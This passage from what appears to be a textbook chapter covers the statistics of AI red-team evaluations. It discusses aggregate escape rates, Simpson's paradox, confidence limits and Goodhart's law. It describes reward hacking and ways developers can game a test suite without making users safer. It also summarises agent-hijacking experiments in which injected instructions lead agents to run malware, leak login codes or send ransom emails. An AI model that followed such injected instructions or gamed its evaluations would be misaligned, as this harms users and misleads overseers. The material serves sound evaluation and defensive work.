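Differences in weights can even reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose that two suppliers each test their own system with 1,000 attacks:

| | Easy attacks | Hard attacks | All attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System A | 9 of 900 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |
| System B | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 103 of 1,000 (10.3%) |

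System B resists both kinds of attack better, yet its aggregate rate is more than twice System A's, because half of System B's tests were hard and only a tenth of System A's were. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

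This kind of reversal can happen only when the two systems face different mixes of easy and hard attacks, because with the same mix, the system that is better in each category is also better overall. With equal numbers of easy and hard attacks, System A would fail 15.5% of tests and System B 10.3%. With 90% easy attacks, the rates would be 3.9% and about 2.5%. Buyers can do this reweighting themselves only if they have the rates for each category, not just the two aggregates.

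The paradox should be rare in random data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of random tables showed a reversal. But test suites aren't random. Suppliers choose their own tests, automated testers that look for weak spots send different attacks to different systems, and a growing suite can change its mix of tests between releases.

Keeping the mix fixed rules out a full reversal, but a category can still get worse unnoticed, as it did in the bank's second release. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a real case when studying whether training a model to be fairer to one group affects others. The pooled results showed no harm, but the ambiguous questions, analysed separately from the clear ones, showed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, but it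 can happen without any difference in mix, because results in the rest of a test can dilute or offset losses in one part.

### What a small category can prove

Breaking a suite into categories shows which ones are weak, but each category's figure is then based on fewer tests. This matters most when a category has no escapes.

Setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the escape rate *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with no escapes in *n* independent tests at 95% confidence:

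upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The limit is 0.5% for zero escapes in 600 tests and about 14% for zero in 20. If the bank's developers repaired the assistant and then saw all 20 hijacking attacks fail, such attacks could still succeed about one time in seven.

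A common shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff also apply it to subgroups, such as one sex or age band. A test category is a subgroup in the same sense.

The usual error bars don't help here because they rely on the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when a category has no escapes, as if 20 tests had proved perfect safety. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated data and found that it usually understates uncertainty in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 100%. For the bank's 3 harmful-content escapes in 600 tests,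 the usual method gives a range from just below zero, which is impossible, to 1.1%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 1.5%.

For hijacking, the Wilson interval is 22% to 61% in the first release and 30% to 70% in the second. The rise from 8 escapes to 10 could easily be chance, and so could the fall in the aggregate rate. If just ten verdicts changed between the releases, eight for the better and two for the worse, ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. The bank has good evidence that hijacking is a serious problem in both releases but little evidence about which release is safer.

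Some published categories are even smaller. In *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, three of the seven categories had only two to four cases each, so a single outcome moved the rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. *SIR* warns against relying on comparisons involving those categories. The uncertainty is greater when tests are variants of one another, and Bowyer and colleagues describe methods that account for this.

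Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change our beliefs about the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. After auditing eight suites, Kaur judged that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The mathematics also implies that relabelling or combining results cannot add evidence that the tests did not supply. A better average can keep the hijacking results from being hidden, but it cannot provide the evidence of 300 tests when only 20 were run.

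### Other ways to combine the categories

A team that wants one number can choose its own weights or use something other than a weighted average. Which of the bank's two releases comes out better depends on which of the common rules the team uses.

| Rule | First release | Second release | Better release |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Aggregate rate | 2.4% | 1.8% | Second |
| Equal weights | 11.0% | 12.3% | First |
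| Severity weights | 20.9% | 25.1% | First |
| Exposure weights | 1.7% | 1.1% | Second |
| Worst category | 40% | 50% | First |
| Geometric mean of safe shares (higher is better) | 87.5% | 85.0% | First |
| Harmonic mean of safe shares (higher is better) | 85.8% | 81.6% | First |

Equal weights stop a large category from dominating the average. A team can also achieve this by writing the same number of tests for every category, which makes the aggregate rate the same as the equal-weight mean. But giving a small category equal weight adds noise. In the bank's first release, the equal-weight mean has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 0.45 for the aggregate rate, and the 20 hijacking tests account for nearly nine-tenths of the equal-weight mean's variance.

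The equal-weight mean also depends on where the builders draw the boundaries between categories. If the bank merges data disclosure and unauthorised actions into one category called "account security", that category has 14 escapes in 80 tests, or 17.5%. The equal-weight mean drops from 11.0% to 5.6% and the worst category's rate drops from 40% to 17.5%, even though every verdict is the same. The aggregate rate has the advantage of staying at 2.4%.

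Severity weights reflect a bank's concerns most closely, but somebody has to choose them. The table gives unauthorised actions a weight of 9, data disclosure 5, harmful content 3, financial advice 2 and prompt leakage 1. A committee more worried about bad publicity might swap the weights for harmful content and unauthorised actions, which would cut the first release's score from 20.9% to about 9%. Severity also varies within a category. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a study of defences for agents, distinguishes four outcomes: the model refuses the attack, the attack delivers part of its malicious content, another layer intercepts it, or it achieves its goal. A single success rate combines these outcomes, although they call for different repairs.

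Exposure weights reflect how often each type of attack occurs, just as Yu and colleagues weight topics by frequency. The table uses assumed shares of real attempts: 70% seek harmful content, 15% the system prompt, 10% financial advice, 4% other customers' data and 1% an account action. The result estimates the share of real attacks that get through, which helps predict how many incidents the bank's staff will have to handle. It is a poor guide to losses unless the bank also multiplies by the cost of each incident. Weights based on past attacks can also mislead, because attackers will try hijacking more often once they learn that it works.

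Reporting the worst category prevents strengths elsewhere from hiding a weakness. But the highest of several noisy figures tends to be too high. If a product has a true escape rate of 5% in each of five categories, and each category has 20 tests, at least one category will show 15% or more about a third of the time. The worst-category figure also doesn't reflect improvements in other categories, so developers who halve the rate of data disclosure get no credit for it when another category is the worst.

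Geometric and harmonic means are compromises that give low values more influence than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both have to be applied to the shares of safe responses, where a low value is bad. Applied to escape rates, they give extra influence to the strongest category. The geometric mean of the bank's escape rates is 4.0% in the first release and exactly zero in the second, because harmful content had no escapes. Even when used correctly, these means are lenient, since an assistant that obeys half of the hijacking attacks can still score 85%.

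The bank could replace the average with a limit for each category, such as 2% for improper advice and 1% for unauthorised actions, and release the product only if every category is within its limit. It would then not need to decide how many bad replies are as harmful as one stolen payment.

Separate limits require a larger suite. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, about 15 times as many hijacking tests as the bank has. More limits also mean more false alarms. If a good product has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent limits by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Teams can reduce false alarms by retesting a failed category with fresh attacks, provided they decide on the procedure before seeing the results.

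A team can publish the category rates alongside the average, whichever averaging rule it uses. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) displays success rates in a grid of harm categories and attack types, coloured by severity. Readers can use the grid to find weak spots without accepting anyone's choice of weights.

### A composite that counts escapes twice

Combining several measures into one score creates further problems. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, 80 in each of five categories. The models received each request first in plain form and then inside a published jailbreak prompt. For readers who want one number, Pal takes the geometric mean of four components:

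- the success rate with jailbreak prompts;
- the share of replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply;
- the rise in the success rate from plain requests to jailbreak prompts;
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for chemical and biological requests.

Few plain requests succeeded, so the rise nearly equals the success rate with jailbreak prompts, and the two have a correlation of 0.996. Pal acknowledges that the composite "counts ASR twice", which gives escapes about half of the total weight instead of a quarter. Removing the third component would change the scores only modestly, raising Mixtral-8x7B from about 58 to about 62.

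The scaling distorts the scores more. Each component runs from 0 for the worst of the 12 models to 100 for the best. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best on every component, so it scores 100 even though 9.4% of the jailbreak prompts worked on it. A zero on any component makes the whole score zero. Adding a thirteenth model could change the scores of the other 12 even if none of them were retested.

Because of the fourth component, the composite score can rise when a model becomes less safe. Llama-3.1-70B scores about 84, with success rates of 21.4% for cybercrime and 10.2% for chemical and biological requests. If the chemical and biological rate doubled to 20.3% and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise by two points, which would lower the score slightly. But the gap between the two categories would almost disappear, and the composite would rise to about 90 under Pal's formula.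 Pal presents the score only as a description of each model's profile and bases the study's conclusions on the separate measures. A team that adopted the score as a target would have an incentive to let more chemical and biological requests through.

### What a single figure is good for

A release decision is a yes or a no, so a team eventually has to reduce the evidence to one or the other. Agreeing on a threshold in advance makes it harder for a team under deadline pressure to explain away a bad result. An aggregate rate and a list of per-category limits can both easily provide that threshold, but the list can also block a product that obeys 40% of hijacking attacks.

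The aggregate rate is more useful for spotting regressions. With a fixed suite and judge, the weights are arbitrary but constant, and pooling 1,000 tests reduces the noise. If a new model doubled the bank's escapes in every category, the aggregate rate would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. That is nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The rates in four of the five categories would each rise by only 1.0 to 1.6 standard errors. Only hijacking, where escapes would rise from 8 to 16 in 20 tests, would give as clear a signal. Comparing the releases test by test can be more sensitive than comparing aggregate rates, because both releases face the same easy and hard attacks. Bowyer and colleagues describe how to calculate error bars for such paired results.

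A single figure may also be enough to rank systems, if systems that resist one type of attack tend to resist the others. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, although those tasks measured knowledge and analysis, not resistance to attack. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, provides more direct evidence. Models that did better overall generally also did better within each of five groups of attacks. But the rates differed substantially between groups, and *BLINDSPOT* recommends reporting both the overall rate and the group rates. A bank might safely use the overall rate to choose between two models, but it needs the group rates to decide whether either model should have access to customers' accounts.

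## Why a rate that is optimised stops tracking safety: the theory

A bank learns more about its assistant's safety from its first measurement of the escape rate than from one taken after developers have spent a year lowering the rate, because some of the changes that lower it don't make customers safer.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody tries to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Optimisation pressure is any process that selects or changes a system to improve its score. For an escape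 rate, this pressure can come from developers choosing between settings, a manager's quarterly target or automated training.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and keeps whatever scores well on it. The bank's goal is to resist the attacks real criminals will try, without turning away honest customers. Its metric is the escape rate on its test suite.

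In regressional Goodhart, the simplest variant, the metric equals the goal plus some noise. Choosing the best score therefore also favours noise that happened to raise the score, so the top scorer will usually be worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation carries a system outside the range in which the metric is reliable. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Similarly, an automated judge might catch blatant failures but miss subtle ones, such as a reply that hints at another customer's balance. While the assistant still fails blatantly, the recorded failure rate falls as the assistant improves. Once developers have fixed the blatant failures, the judge misses most of those that remain, so a rate near zero is little evidence of safety. *Embedded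 Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without anyone learning more. Developers do much the same when they block the exact text of the suite's attacks. In a subtler case, the teacher trains pupils in exam technique, which raises their scores on two different tests but makes each score a worse predictor of the other. Similarly, a model trained to recognise the style of red-team prompts could do well on the suite and still obey an attacker who writes like an ordinary customer.

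In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. Thieves who know which suite a bank uses can look for attacks it doesn't include. Staff respond to incentives too. In a possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a bank that paid its red team for every failure found might receive 50 trivial variants of one attack.

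Any of these mechanisms could cause a gap between the suite score and results on new attacks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) insist that naming a variant requires evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom. The bank could get some of that evidence by changing one thing at a time. If the gap appears even on new attacks written the same way as the old ones, luck in selection is a likely cause. If old attacks work again after rewording, a filter is probably matching text. A human check of the judge's verdicts would find its blind spots, and skilled attackers with time to adapt would look for the weaknesses a thief would want to exploit.

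### The best of 20 settings

Suppose the bank's developers try 20 guardrail settings on the same 200 attacks. Every setting has a true escape rate of 5%, and which attacks get through varies at random from one setting to the next. On average, a setting lets 10 attacks through, but some settings do better by luck. If *X* is the number of escapes under one setting, the expected number under the best of the 20 is

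E[lowest count] = Σ P(X ≥ k)²⁰ ≈ 4.7, summed over k = 1 to 200,

because the lowest count is at least *k* only when all 20 counts are. The winner therefore shows an average rate of about 2.4%. The developers could report in good faith that they had halved the escape rate, although no setting is better than any other.

Trying more settings makes the illusion larger, and the best of 100 would show about 1.6%. A larger suite makes it smaller. With 2,000 attacks, the best of 20 would show about 4.1%. The illusion also shrinks if the settings tend to fail on the same attacks, because their scores then differ less.

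On a held-out set of 200 fresh attacks, the winner's luck doesn't carry over, so its expected rate returns to 5%. If 10 of those attacks get through, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, which just excludes 2.4%. The fresh set still has a 6% chance of showing 2.5% or less, so a larger one would be better.

The held-out set works only while nobody tunes to it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model and the holdout data are no longer independent. The score can then keep improving while true performance does not. If the developers reject the winner, test the runner-up on the same fresh attacks and continue down the list, they are again picking the best of 20.

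*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, even though entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data before a separate set, used once, decided the final ranking. But those competitions had a neutral organiser who owned the test set and controlled submissions, as *Ecosystem*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, points out. A product team usually owns its suite, can read every attack in it and can run it as often as it likes.

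Selection also finds better settings when they exist. Suppose the true rates across settings and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About half of any apparent advantage is then real, so a setting measured at 2% when the average is 5% has an expected true rate of about 3.5%. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can make this correction.

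### Effort moves to what is scored

Luck can lower a rate when nothing has changed. Incentives can lower it through real work, at the expense of work elsewhere.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. They begin with proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. In the main version of the model, the worker divides his attention between tasks, and how burdensome he finds the work depends only on the total attention he gives. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The employer may even do best to pay a fixed wage and ignore a good measure he already has.

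Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Their main result assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to its evaluation and that its resources are finite. They also assume that the system behaves as if it were dividing a fixed budget of effort to maximise a weighted sum, with diminishing returns on each dimension. If *wᵢ* is the true importance of dimension *i* and *rᵢ* is its weight in the evaluation, the system acts as if the importance were

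λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one.

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designer's real goals.

The same mathematics applies to a team of developers. Suppose the bank's developers have 100 hours to divide between attacks in the suite and equally important attacks outside it, and protection grows with the square root of the hours spent. The best split is 50 hours each. With *r* and *w* both equal to 1 and λ at 0.5, the developers spend 80 hours on attacks in the suite and 20 on those outside it. Total protection is 5% lower than with the even split, but protection against attacks outside the suite is 37% lower. With λ at 0.9, the developers spend about one hour on attacks outside the suite.

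Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, unscored dimensions never get more than the ideal amount of effort and the total value always falls short of the ideal. They do not prove that optimisation leaves a system worse than before. With 300 hours and the same 80/20 split, the developers would spend 60 hours on attacks outside the suite, more than they would under the ideal split of a 100-hour budget.

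Some of the further claims are false, including the claim that a scored dimension gets too little effort whenever its weight in the evaluation is below its true importance. In the bank example, cutting the suite's weight from 1 to 0.8 still leaves the suite with 76 hours, well above the ideal 50.

A fifth assumption is that each of an agent's tools can fail on its own and that some pairs can fail in combination. Three tools make three pairs, ten make 45 and 20 make 190. Wang and Huang prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but this relies on a link between coverage and harm that their main result doesn't establish. In the square-root example, total protection is 5% below the ideal when half the dimensions are scored and only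 0.5% below it when 1% are, because scoring so few draws little effort away from the rest. The loss would be larger if those few had much heavier weights.

Wang and Huang present their boldest ideas as conjectures. Above some level of capability, a system might put effort into making its output harder to evaluate. Within some range of capability, a more capable system might then serve its designer worse. They give partial arguments for both conjectures but acknowledge that they have not proved a key step.

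Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest one remedy, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives for the first. The bank could make one team responsible for the regression suite and give open-ended red teaming to another team with no target for the escape rate.

Another remedy is to hide the tests. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter and a developer who may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer gains nothing from work on unlisted tasks. But if the evaluator draws tests at random from a private list, the developer does best to prepare for everything that might be on it, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. This works well only if the developer's guesses about the list match what matters to the public.

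The benefit can also fade as the developer sees more tests. When the developer has seen *m* tests and there are *F* possible tasks, Truong and colleagues' upper limit on the harm from specialising is proportional to m/(m + F). Drawing fewer tests each time slows the growth of *m* but makes the scores noisier. In the long run, the evaluator has to keep adding newly discovered tasks.

### When more optimisation helps, stalls or harms

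El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask what happens as optimisation gets stronger. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, and look at the value of *G* among the options with the highest *M*. The answer depends largely on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ, meaning how common extreme values are. Extreme values are very rare in a normal (bell-curve) distribution, which has light tails, and much more common in a power-law distribution, which has heavy tails.

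Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this work to cases in which the goal and the error depend on each other. They define four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the metric stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the metric fades | Normal goal and error |
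| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | It falls towards its minimum | Exponential goal, with a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest |

In the benign case, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G, the average value of G among options that score above a high threshold *m* is about *m* × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point on the metric corresponds to about 0.8 points on the goal. Optimisation is still worthwhile, though the goal improves less than the metric does.

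El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the goal is bounded and the metric's error follows a power law, stricter selection on the metric first raises the goal and then returns it to the average for unselected options. They estimate that in this case, with a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. By their formula, picking the best of 20 would require a correlation of about 0.999.

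In their simulation of a content recommender, the metric understated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate with the highest metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539.

An escape rate lies between 0 and 100%, so its error can't be as extreme as the theorems require, and they apply only by analogy. The danger comes from rare settings with very large errors. For example, 999 of 1,000 possible guardrail settings might have true escape rates of around 5%. The last one blocks the exact wordings in the suite and little else, so it shows no escapes on the suite but has a true rate of 10%. Developers who try 20 settings at random have a 2% chance of including it. An automated search through all 1,000 will almost certainly rank it first, and so select a setting with about twice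 the true escape rate of the others.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation. That default is open to doubt, because the theorems cover particular distributions and nobody knows which ones describe real systems. The first point does apply to test suites, because a suite's results alone cannot reveal where its errors lie. But a bank can notice a turning point it could not predict, because fresh attacks, incident reports and customer complaints provide separate evidence about the goal. If the suite's rate keeps falling while these don't improve, the developers should stop tuning to the suite.

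### Five ways to lower the rate without making customers safer

The bank's assistant started with 24 escapes in 1,000 tests, or 2.4%. Each change below would lower that rate. The fourth row assumes that four of the six data disclosures did not include a full account number.

| Change | New rate | What customers still face | How to detect it |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Block the exact wording of the 24 successful attacks | 0% | Reworded attacks that work as before | Reword old attacks and write new ones |
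| Refuse every question about investing or borrowing | 2.0% | No answers to ordinary questions | Test harmless requests on the same subjects |
| Drop the 20 hijacking tests as unrealistic | 1.6% | Hijacking attacks that work 40% of the time | List every test removed, with the reason |
| Count a data disclosure only if it includes a full account number | 2.0% | Leaks of names and balances | Score the same replies under both rules |
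| Fix the three largest categories first | 1.4% | All 14 of the data and account escapes | Report the rate for each category |

Refusing more is a partial exception, because the attacks do fail, but honest customers also have more of their requests refused. On FORTRESS, some models had low risk scores but refused many harmless prompts. Fixing the largest categories first also improves safety, but it is the wrong order for a bank. Cutting the harmful-content rate by one point lowers the aggregate rate 30 times as much as cutting the hijacking rate by one point.

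None of these changes requires bad faith. Hijacking tests are often awkward to run, and a judge may well have been too strict. An automated tuning process has no motives and will keep any available change that lowers the figure.

Stanford AIMS Lab matches several kinds of gaming by developers to technical remedies, such as refreshing the tests or adding noise to holdout scores. It offers no technical remedy for an evaluator with a stake in the result, and proposes audits and institutional separation instead. A product team that writes, runs and reports its own suite has such a stake.

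### When gains carry over to new attacks

Fixing the failures that a suite finds can still improve safety, because each attack that stops working leaves attackers with one fewer option. Ulurmak and Kurban also stress that stronger optimisation can improve the real target as well as expose flaws in the metric, so researchers have to measure its effect rather than assume it is harmful.

How much a repair improves safety depends on what it changes. Suppose a hijacking attack works in 100 wordings, and the suite contains five of them. If the developers filter out those five, the other 95 still work. The filter stops 5% of attackers who pick a wording at random and try once, but barely delays those who can keep trying. If the developers instead have ordinary software check every transfer against the customer's request, all 100 wordings fail, and so do transfer attacks that nobody has written yet.

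Wang and Huang's model allows for this kind of spillover. When the same work improves both scored and unscored dimensions, the distortion shrinks, but it remains as long as some unscored dimensions are only loosely related to the scored ones.

The suite also has to resemble future attacks. A lower rate on a large random sample of attacks is good evidence about other attacks from the same source, unless the developers have tried many versions against that sample. It is weaker evidence about attacks in another language or through a new tool, and weakest about attackers who study the repaired product and adapt. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask for tests of the defended system with both held-out attacks and new adaptive attacks. They want the results to include over-refusal, usefulness on ordinary tasks, the number of attempts allowed and the judge's reliability.

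The bank can estimate how much of a gain carries over to new attacks by running them against both the old version and the repaired one, as experiments with unseen prompts do. If the escape rate falls from 10% to 2% on the suite and from 10% to 6% on the new attacks, half of the gain has carried over. Testing only the repaired version would not be enough, because the new attacks might be easier or harder than the suite. The comparison also requires that the same judge score every test and that the repaired version refuse no more harmless requests than the old one.

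A fix that blocks few attacks beyond those it was built for can still be worth making. A filter for known wordings stops people who copy attacks from the internet, who may be most of the attackers a small public chatbot faces. A bank whose assistant can move money also has to plan for attackers who will reword them.

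## Experiments that break the escape rate down by category

The bank assistant's rates of 0.5% for harmful content and 40% for hijacking are invented, but experiments on real models have found even wider gaps between categories. These gaps are hard to explain because a high rate in one category can mean that the model is weak there, that the category's tests contain stronger attacks, or that its scoring rule counts acceptable replies as failures.

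### Five hijacking tasks and one average

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the study *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025 and updated it that December. The experiments used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: Workspace (email, a calendar and a cloud drive), Slack (workplace chat and web pages), Travel (flights and hotels) and Banking (accounts and bills). In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, and the data the agent reads along the way contain an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The first version paired each of 97 user tasks with every injection task in the same environment, which made 629 cases.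 AgentDojo now has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code scores each case by checking the environment afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a model as judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was then among the models most resistant to hijacking, but newer models have long since replaced it. The study singled out five injection tasks:

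- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time, but the rates for the five tasks differed widely. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. Attempts to steal files succeeded much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing them despite the lower rate, because a single success would do so much damage.

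A model can respond differently to the same input, so CAISI also tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had the same 57% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. A fifth never did, which suggests that the 57% combines attacks that succeed easily with attacks that almost never do.

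The rate also depended heavily on who wrote the attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in Workspace. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks. On the held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they were developed only in Workspace. CAISI does not state how many runs these percentages are based on, but a sevenfold rise is too large to be chance in any reasonably sized sample.

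The success rate of an injection task can depend on how difficult the task is as well as on how well the model resists it. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, attacks succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of the text that the agent reads. One Travel task never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack even if the user's information had leaked.

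The ransom task also has several steps, so its low rate may partly reflect the agent's failure to complete them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after falling for the attack. Low rates on long tasks may therefore rise as models improve. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a partial check in AgentDojo, which can give the agent each injection task as an ordinary request to see whether the agent can do it at all.

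Faulty tests can distort a category too. NIST's version of the framework, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs in the original tasks and omits some low-quality ones. If a bug prevents an attack from succeeding, the system appears to resist it every time. Travel originally had seven injection tasks, so one broken task would make a seventh of its cases look safe.

Later models remain vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once, and some far more often than others.

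### Ten kinds of harm and 20 models

AgentDojo covers only hijacking. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) compares different kinds of harmful content. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool he used. The tool wrote 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, and Contreras sent all 250 to 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. The AI model that wrote the prompts also judged whether each reply was safe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts on which a second AI system found the judge inconsistent, leaving 226 prompts and 4,520 replies.

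| Domain | Average share of safe replies | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
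| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The overall average was 73.2%, but the strongest and weakest domains were 71 points apart. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but replied safely to only 45.5% of the privacy and impersonation prompts. Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation despite having the worst overall score, 52.4%.

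Contreras found clear statistical differences between domains, but no two models differed significantly after he corrected for multiple comparisons, so the ranking of models is less certain. Claude Haiku 3.5 replied safely to ten of 22 prompts (45.5%), with a Wilson interval of 27% to 65%.

The prompts varied in difficulty. Contreras's misinformation examples mostly ask whether a well-known falsehood is true, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, so a model can pass by answering honestly. For sexual content, he instructed the tool to write more challenging prompts and supplied examples. He did neither for privacy and impersonation, so extra effort by the tester cannot explain the lowest score.

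The definition of a failure probably matters more there. The policy on privacy and impersonation forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. Contreras acknowledges that developers may see the impersonation of public figures as satire or creative writing and restrict it less. One of the prompts he dropped asked for fictional legal disputes involving Taylor Swift, which illustrates how hard the line was to draw. The 24.3% is good evidence that models often broke Aymara's policy, but much weaker evidence that they would disclose a customer's private data, which a bank would have to test separately.

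A human check doesn't settle this. One person reviewed 226 replies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts and agreed with 93% of the verdicts. The sample had only about 23 replies per domain, and a reviewer who applies the same broad policy as the judge will reach the same broad results.

### Type of harm and type of attack

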